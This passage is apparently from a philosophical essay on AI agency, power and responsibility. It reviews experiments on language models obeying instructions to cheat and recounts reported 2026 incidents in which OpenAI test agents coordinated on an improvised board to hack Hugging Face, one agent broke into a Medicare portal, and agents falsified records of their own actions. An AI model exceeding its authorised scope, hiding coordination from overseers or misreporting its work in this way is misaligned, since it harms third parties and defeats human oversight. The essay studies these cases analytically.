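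The experiments provide less evidence about Lazar's other two conditions. The researchers chose the position and instructed the models to persuade by giving information. But they set the aim for the canvassers too, and a canvasser, like the trustee with the three grandchildren, can have power over people while serving someone else's purpose. The researchers' control therefore doesn't show that whatever power there was belonged to them.

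Whether the models exercised power of their own depends on how far the researchers controlled what they did. The researchers could stop the experiment or change the instructions, but when a reply arrived in under a second, nobody could have read it before the participant did. Some models also made far more false claims than others. Similarly, Dana's bank controls its lending to freelancers in general but not the decision on her file. A better test of whether a model has power of its own would be to restrict it, for instance to true claims, and count how often it breaks the restriction before anyone can intervene.

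Hackenburg and colleagues worry mainly about the power of people, since campaigns and companies with the best models could gain influence over everyone else. Even if both sides in an election had the same model, its developer could affect the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The developer would then have power over voters, while the model might have none. But if the model argued better for one side and nobody at the company knew, nobody would be directing that effect, and it would be harder to treat the model as a mere instrument of the company.

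### Cheating with a dial

A person who gives a machine a loose goal may get a dishonest result without asking for one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die-roll task that psychologists and economists often use to measure cheating. Participants see a die roll and earn as many cents as the number they report. In this version, everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

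In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reports, and how | What cheating takes | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | Writing a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Choosing training data with inflated reports | About 50% |
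| A machine with a goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, about 200 people again reported for themselves, and about 600 could choose whether to delegate. About half of those 600 delegated, and honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

The last figure probably overstates the dishonesty a little. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so someone who moved it one notch was counted as partly cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

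The machine behind the dial was a simple program that adjusted the list of rolls until the total matched the setting. The experiment shows that many people will ask for a dishonest result if they don't have to spell out the lie, and this would be true even if no machine ever had a reason for anything. A manager at Dana's bank who would never write "refuse carpenters" might be comfortable with "minimize defaults", even if she suspected that both instructions would have the same effect. Because the program had no discretion, the experiment doesn't show that machines with goals choose to cheat.

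### Orders to cheat

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A fourth study used a more realistic task, in which participants earned money and then declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants meant their human agents to declare slightly more of the income (85 per cent) than their machines (83 per cent).

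The agents themselves differed much more in how often they obeyed. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to human agents, whom they paid to comply, and to four language models. Across the two tasks, the human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of them and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. In the tax task, the models obeyed about 60 per cent.

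When the researchers then added a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating on the die rolls, but the other three models mostly continued. All four usually reported honestly only when the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting.

Unlike the delegation experiment with the dial, this is evidence about the systems. A person who gives up money rather than lie seems to treat the dishonesty as a reason against the act. Most of these models gave dishonesty little weight unless someone had forbidden the act outright. They may still have acted for a reason, just as a clerk who does whatever the boss says may act because the boss said so. The models also obeyed less often when the lie took money from a charity, so their behavior depended somewhat on the circumstances. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the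 rates may be quite different for current ones.

A model's obedience is also evidence about whether it has power of its own. A loan officer who won't carry out an unfair policy limits what the bank can do to Dana, whereas a model that carries out nearly every instruction extends the bank's power and shows little sign of having its own. This holds only when the instruction determines the outcome, as "always report six" does. A capable model given only the goal on the dial would have to decide for itself whether to cheat.

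People also use other people in this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants who could appoint someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. The paper's own result, as its title indicates, was that delegating to machines encouraged prosocial behavior. This is the opposite of what happened in the die-roll studies, so the effect of delegating to a machine probably depends a good deal on the task.

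### Jarvis and the potato fields

Other researchers describe a harmful act and ask people what they think of whoever did it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. For some participants Jarvis was an employee, for others a subcontracting firm, and for the rest "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in only some versions. Depending on the version, many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was harmed.

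Participants attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the employee and the firm, and about as little desire to pollute. Stuart and Kneer thought people might be speaking loosely about the robot, so they let participants rate four descriptions side by side: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in scare quotes, that he had information, and that he was aware. Participants did not favour the weaker descriptions any more for the robot than for the employee.

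This is less impressive than it sounds, because participants read in the story that Jarvis knows. The question therefore tests whether they understood the story, and anyone who disagrees has probably misread it. The scare quotes don't fully solve the problem. Readers of Aesop would agree, without scare quotes, that the fox wanted the grapes, but we couldn't infer from this what they think about real foxes.

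Whether people say that an AI system has a mind depends heavily on how researchers ask. In research by Banks that Stuart and Kneer review, people attributed mental states to a robot as readily as to a human when both behaved alike, but when Banks asked outright whether the robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no. Answers also depend on which part of the mind the question is about. In a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2,399 people rated a social robot above chimpanzees, dogs and babies for capacities such as planning and self-control. As Freire and colleagues point out, these ratings are separate from ratings for feelings such as pain, so people who credit an AI system with planning needn't think that it has any welfare or moral standing.

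Participants blamed Jarvis much more if he knew about the pollution, whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a firm. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm. They also blamed a robot that had known of the danger less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm. Human wrongdoers usually get more blame when the results are worse. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people start to look for a human who is really responsible. They had not predicted this drop in blame, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak, so the finding would need repeating.

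In other studies, results differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Stuart and Kneer cite one by Hong and Williams, close to Dana's case, in which participants blamed a human and an AI equally for using racist assumptions to decide on a prisoner's parole. They also cite studies in which people blamed AI drivers more than human ones, and others in which people judged an AI less at fault than a person. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robots more than humans for giving the same moral advice.

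Nearly all these participants read about an imaginary machine. *People may punish not blame robots* (2021) compared a laboratory study with online studies in which participants watched videos of a robot admitting to doing wrong. Some online participants were willing to punish the robot, but those in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish it. Questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor guide to how Dana would treat the agent that refused her.

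### Whether the company gets off more lightly

If people blame a machine, they might blame its owner less. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested this on 347 people with another story about Jarvis. This time Jarvis was always a robot, and it was aware of a 20 per cent risk that the fertilizer would pollute the water. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as potatoes and dollars but not pollution or human health. The second version had all of these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think. The third also had something like emotions.

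Participants blamed the second and third versions considerably more than the first, and the emotions made no difference. Kneer and Stuart infer that people start to blame a machine once it can understand other minds. But the second version also had the concept of pollution, which the first lacked, and that alone may explain the result.

They also conclude that the more sophisticated the robot, the less people blame the company that uses it. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference in the company's blame was small and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The differences in how wrong and how reckless the company seemed were clearer, but participants may have been judging the company's choice of manager, without moving any blame from the company to the robot. It is more reckless to put a robot in charge of fertilizer if it has no concept of pollution, just as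 it would be worse for a bank to leave Dana's loan to a crude spreadsheet than to a careful officer. One could separate these explanations by keeping the robot's abilities the same and changing only whether participants read that it "decided" or that it "produced an output".

So people blame machines in stories, but these experiments don't establish that they excuse the owners as a result. Some worry that organisations might use AI to make responsibility disappear, which Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call an "ethics sink" in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. So far, this worry is based more on argument than on measurement.

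### What a majority can show

Suppose a survey found that most people think AI systems act for reasons. This would be good evidence that they do only if people were much less likely to think so of systems that don't. There is plenty of evidence that people see agency where there is none. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move around described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot discussed by Freire and colleagues, attributed understanding to it because of superficial cues in its language. One evolutionary explanation is that we err on the side of seeing agents because failing to notice a predator may be fatal, while a false alarm does little harm.

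Such a judgement might be only weak evidence, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 80 per cent of people would say that a fluent system acts for reasons if it does, and 75 per cent would say so if it doesn't. If we start out undecided, learning that one person says so raises the probability that the system acts for reasons from 50 per cent to only 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75), or about 52 per cent. Asking a thousand more people would not help much if they all share a tendency to say so either way.

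Cappelen and Dever reply, in effect, that the comparison with ELIZA is unfair, because the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models also become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might produce a stronger illusion. The second point is better, because a lasting impression rules out some crude explanations, such as a few stock phrases, but not a good imitation.

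Philosophers who think that having a mind depends on being interpretable as having one can give people's judgements more weight, but not simply by counting them. Dennett's test is whether treating the system as a believer predicts what it will do. A study could ask experienced loan officers to predict an AI agent's decisions on 200 loan files from what it seems to want and believe, then compare their accuracy with that of a simple statistical rule. If the officers did better, that would be some evidence that the agent has beliefs and desires, and it would not matter if most of the public disagreed.

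What people think may also matter if responsibility depends on social practice. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes a broad tradition, named after the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that starts from our relationships and from reactions such as resentment. If resentment of machines became a settled part of how people live with them, someone in this tradition might have to take it seriously. Stuart and Kneer similarly say that even mistaken blame would eventually gain moral and legal significance if it became widespread. But a practice of blaming a machine would require more than rating its blame at five out of seven. People would have to demand answers from the machine, accept some of its excuses and change how they treat it afterwards. In Strawson's tradition, some reactions can also be out of place, and many philosophers think resenting a robot is one of them.

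Surveys are better evidence about what words mean. If competent speakers say without hesitation that a robot knew something, the ordinary concept of knowledge may not require consciousness, and a philosopher who says that it does would need to explain why people talk this way. Such a finding could matter to the argument over whether Dana's agent had a reason, since that argument is partly about what "reason" means. But it wouldn't show that the agent meets even the ordinary standard for having one.

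People's beliefs about a system can also change how much power it has. If Dana takes the refusal for an expert judgement of her finances, she may give up on the van, but if she takes it for a glitch, she will probably try another bank. The agent affects her more in the first case, even if she is wrong about what it is.

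## What incidents with deployed systems show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and the company did not realise what they had done until a week after the attack ended. Customers were not using these agents, but the agents' actions affected another company's systems. We can therefore ask who acted, for what reason, and under whose control, as Dana did about her refusal.

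The press soon called the models "rogue", as if they had been pursuing a goal that nobody set. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, thought OpenAI had simply used bots to exploit another company's weaknesses. The National (2026) quotes her complaint that people were discussing the models and "not what OpenAI just did". OpenAI's own descriptions give some support to both views. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls them "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

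### The task and the attackers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent,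 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be done as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks as never solved by any model, and found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

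This partly supports Gebru, because OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and let some of them work for days. But those conditions explain only why the agents looked for another way. If an accountant forges an entry because the books won't balance, we may blame her employer for setting an impossible deadline, but we still say that she forged the entry.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but METR judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, so most had both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time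 to check these classifications carefully.

Better evidence for METR's view comes from what the agents did not do. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have got full marks by handing in these flags, because OpenAI ran no check on how an agent had obtained them. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. (METR writes of what the agents "believed" and "wanted", and these words have only their behavioural sense here.)

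Someone who assumed only that the agents wanted a high score would have expected them to hand in the flags and stop. To predict that they would look for information about the scorer, one also has to attribute the false belief to them. On Dennett's view, this counts in favour of saying that they had beliefs. If they acted for a reason, that reason was a false consideration, as Othello's was.

In the transcripts that METR read, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These transcripts are evidence against what Fortune (2026) suggested in late July, that the models might not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent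 "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about that.

One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. A few others limited what they did. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed an agent's behaviour, and found no agent that tried to alert a person. So the agents could at least write down a consideration against the attack, but most gave it little weight.

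### Helping the others

The agents' readiness to help one another is the best candidate for a goal that nobody set. OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, yet some ran experiments to benefit the group even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks, and others passed on their notes as their runs were ending.

A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators discussed the case, offered a simpler explanation, that perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and communicating was useful for that. This explains much of the behavior. An agent with an impossible task had little to lose, and some of the volunteers wrote as much. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. But the explanation does not account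 for agents that set up experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended. In METR's paraphrase, one of them reasoned that it would not see the evidence and that leaving it for the others would be altruistic.

OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, but it found that agents had sometimes improvised their own channels during training, and that the training then reinforced this. It also found that training had rewarded cheating, as when an agent that had to recreate a hidden program copied it instead and earned the reward.

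Nobody at OpenAI chose these goals, but OpenAI's reward signal strengthened them. Something similar happens when a bank pays its loan officers a bonus for every loan and some of them start lending to people who can't repay. The officers are pursuing a goal the bank never gave them, and the bank was careless to pay them that way. The two readings of the Hugging Face attack are compatible in the same way. The incident does not settle whether a goal that came from training can be a model's own.

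### Orders from other agents

Some agents took their tasks from other agents. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had received work that originated with that coordinator. METR thinks agents may have treated such requests as instructions. If so, the immediate source of their goals was another agent rather than OpenAI or themselves.

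The agents also developed rules for pausing and vetoing each other's plans. One agent had gained the means to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others whether it should. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. The rules worked less well when an agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object, got no reply and went ahead.

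The coordinators therefore had some influence over the other agents, although they could not force them to comply, so it would be misleading to say that 700 agents each decided independently to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, most of them quickly.

### What OpenAI could stop

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and already using an improvised message board, and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and made it unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the agents' access and made repairs, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents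 had started a new message board.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and ended when Hugging Face locked the agents out. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July. The next day it connected its agents with the attack and shut the test down. On 25 July it stopped all work with the main model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

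OpenAI could evidently stop the agents once it decided to. In June it did not use that ability, like a bank that could easily review its refusals but doesn't. Its position was weaker in July, because it had tried to prevent further trouble and failed, and the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood what the message board meant. It still controlled whether the test ran, but during the attack it did not foresee or direct what the agents did, and it did not stop them in time. Since the agents seriously affected Hugging Face and at least one of them held back, they come close to meeting Lazar's conditions for having power of their own during those three days.

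OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. When it later tested models with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. So OpenAI had a way to direct the agents much better and had decided not to use it during the test. That is strong evidence for the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show that the agents had no goals.

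### The Medicare portal

The second case happened during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent tried to get unpublished data from one health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

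Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The delays were much longer than in the Hugging Face case.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI connected its agents with it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
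| The public learnt of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then emailed a public address for security tips. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

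On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had delayed because it wanted to establish more facts first, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The article also reports that the chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also told the committee that staff had contacted technical counterparts because they saw the breach as a technical matter.

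Kwon described the breach as accidental. In Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, he says the models had reached government websites in ways that the company had not directed. The breach was an accident for OpenAI, but the agent did not reach the portal by chance, since it tried one source and, when that failed, tried another. Ward and colleagues' test would be to give a copy of the agent the spending figures at the start. If the copy left the portal alone, that would be evidence that the original had broken in to get the figures. The agent would then have intended the break-in as a means, in the thin sense of "intended", although nobody at OpenAI intended it.

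OpenAI had asked for the figures, so this incident is weaker evidence than the agents' cooperation in July that agents had a goal nobody set. Only the means were the agent's own idea, if they were anyone's idea.

It is harder to say how much control OpenAI had. It now spends more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for such incidents, so it could not easily have checked everything its agents did. But Kwon told the committee that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. A precaution of this kind would probably have revealed the breach in June, but it might not have prevented it. The alarm recently enabled OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, but the agent had already got in.

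### Moltbook

People can also mistake human influence for an AI system acting on its own initiative. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted attention in early 2026 partly because its agents appeared to be developing a shared story about their consciousness. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces this story to accounts that showed clear signs of human involvement.

The study separates accounts by the timing of their activity. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at fairly even intervals, while a person steps in at irregular times. The usual measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. In a made-up example, gaps of 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes give about 0.02, and gaps of 5, 10, 200 and 25 minutes give about 1.35.

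A reset of the tokens that agents used to log in provided a separate check. It affected the two groups differently, because accounts with even timing could not return until their operators noticed the outage and logged them in again. The reset also showed that operators could keep even the most autonomous agents off the site by not logging them back in.

The agents rarely conversed with each other without people. 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never commented on the first agent's posts in return. Threads that people had started attracted more attention at first but lost it faster.

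*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined the site's first three and a half days and found a network shaped much like human ones, with any two agents separated by about three links on average. Its author could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents, and notes that many kinds of network have this shape. The timing method gives better evidence of who was involved, but it cannot show whose idea a post was. An account that posts at perfectly even intervals may be playing a character its owner described in the prompt, and uneven timing may come from an owner who does nothing but restart the software when it crashes.

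### Delegating the investigation

METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a more ordinary case of delegation. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents looked for patterns, picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that the investigators tried to spot-check this work but found it hard to interpret and had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

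People had set the goal here, and METR did not notice these agents lying. But the agents partly determined what the investigators saw, and the investigators could correct only the errors they caught.

### What the records leave open

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which it thinks cover a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcripts, often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

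The agents' written reasoning may also leave out what caused their actions, as happened in the experiments where models did not mention the hint that had changed their answer. An agent that wrote about helping its peers may have joined the attack because of something it did not mention.

Company accounts are hard to check from outside. OpenAI chose the period that METR examined, and their agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The explanation that training rewarded the behaviour therefore rests on OpenAI's own review. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials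 among the things the agent consulted.

Whether OpenAI was careless depends mostly on what its staff knew on each date and which precautions they could have taken, and internal messages could establish that. Learning what the agents were pursuing would require running them again under different conditions. If they still attacked Hugging Face when they had the scorer's code from the start, they were not doing it to learn about the scorer. If they still gave up their own chances to help others when all their tasks were solvable, having nothing to lose would not explain their behavior. If adding one sentence telling them to stay within their task ended the attacks, it would be hard to maintain that they had a strong goal of their own. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction does not show that one sentence would be enough, because OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together.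 METR could not run any of these tests on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers.

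## How courts and legislatures have answered

Courts often have to decide who is responsible for what a machine did without knowing what goal, if any, the machine was pursuing. So far they have nearly always attributed the machine's output to a person or organisation, but they have disagreed about which one and whether anyone's state of mind matters.

### Agents and instruments

In US common law, both the principal and the agent must be persons. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of this law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and courts often consult, says a computer program can be neither. It classes programs, "at present", as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

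The AI agent that refused Dana is therefore not the bank's agent in the legal sense, no matter how much the bank lets it decide. It is a tool, and a tool has no authority to exceed, so the bank can't disown the refusal as unauthorized, as a principal sometimes can when an agent acts without authority.

Contracts require intention, so lawyers had to explain how two computers could form a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all US states have adopted, allows "electronic agents" to do so even if no person knows about it. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines. "Agent" here means only a program that can act without anyone reviewing what it does.

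How much discretion software has can still matter legally. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants for employers, alleging discrimination. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She warned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could gut anti-discrimination law. She also relied on Mobley's allegation that the software took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. Dana's agent differs from the bank's spreadsheet in the same way. But Lin used this distinction to decide whether a company other than the employer could be answerable, and the agent in her ruling was Workday, not its software.

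### What the programmer knew

In February 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about a contract between programs. In April 2017, a fault had cut Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange off from outside market prices. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether for 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

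Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 must have known it. If so, the contracts might be void. But nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges considered what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when market data ran short, but he had not expected to profit from anyone's mistake, so Quoine lost on the contract claim.

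Jonathan Mance dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have suspected a serious error.

The majority in *Quoine* stressed that the program was deterministic and did only what its programmer had designed it to do. But the programmer's beliefs were relevant because he had personally chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin, not because the program was deterministic. A language model whose software always takes the most probable token is also deterministic, yet its developers may have no view about the decision it will make.

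Suppose Dana now gets her own AI agent to look for a loan, and it accepts an offer at 0.05 per cent interest, which another bank's software made by mistake. Under the majority's test, a court would have to ask what the developers of Dana's agent believed about this offer, and they probably believed nothing. A court could still decide the case under Mance's test, because any reasonable borrower would suspect an error, and it wouldn't have to find beliefs in the software. Simon Thorley, the trial judge, had compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender, but he expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

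### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

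Air Canada may not have meant to argue that its chatbot was a separate entity, since that description is the tribunal's. The argument was weak in any case, because employers are often liable for what their human representatives tell customers, so even legal personhood for the chatbot would not by itself have excused the airline. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

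### Amazon and the shopping assistant

When a customer sends an AI agent to someone else's website, the visit could be the act of the customer, the company that supplies the agent, or the agent itself. The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity depended on whose act it was.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

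Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district judge provisionally barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the judge found that the Assistant's access could be unlawful even if the customer had permitted it. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users may legally access online platforms.

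Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, and argued that software has no intent beyond the user's instructions. Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper", and argued that this autonomous action was Perplexity's, since Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Both companies therefore denied that the act was the Assistant's own.

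Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held for the court that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. He called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", citing another federal statute's definition of "whoever". That definition covers corporations, partnerships and societies as well as individuals, so the Assistant's lack of a human mind could not be what excluded it.

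Smith found that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's system, because access means entering a computer system and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The Act is also mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning against liability. Smith worried, too, that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary customers into criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

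None of this settles who controlled the shopping. The user supplied the aim, but the instructions for each step came from Perplexity's servers, so someone asking only who was in control might well have named the company. Smith left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. He also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

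Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) infers that a more autonomous agent might make its developer liable. Smith mentioned a somewhat different possibility, that of more control by the company. A more autonomous agent may instead leave its developer with less control over what it does.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the court. It also blocked Meta's assistant Muse and told users that unauthorised agents violate conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract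 law instead of hacking law. The August opinion had left Amazon free to do this.

At a hearing on 20 November, a federal judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim does not raise the hard question, since courts have long attributed employees' acts to their employers. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

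### Whether a decision needs a mind

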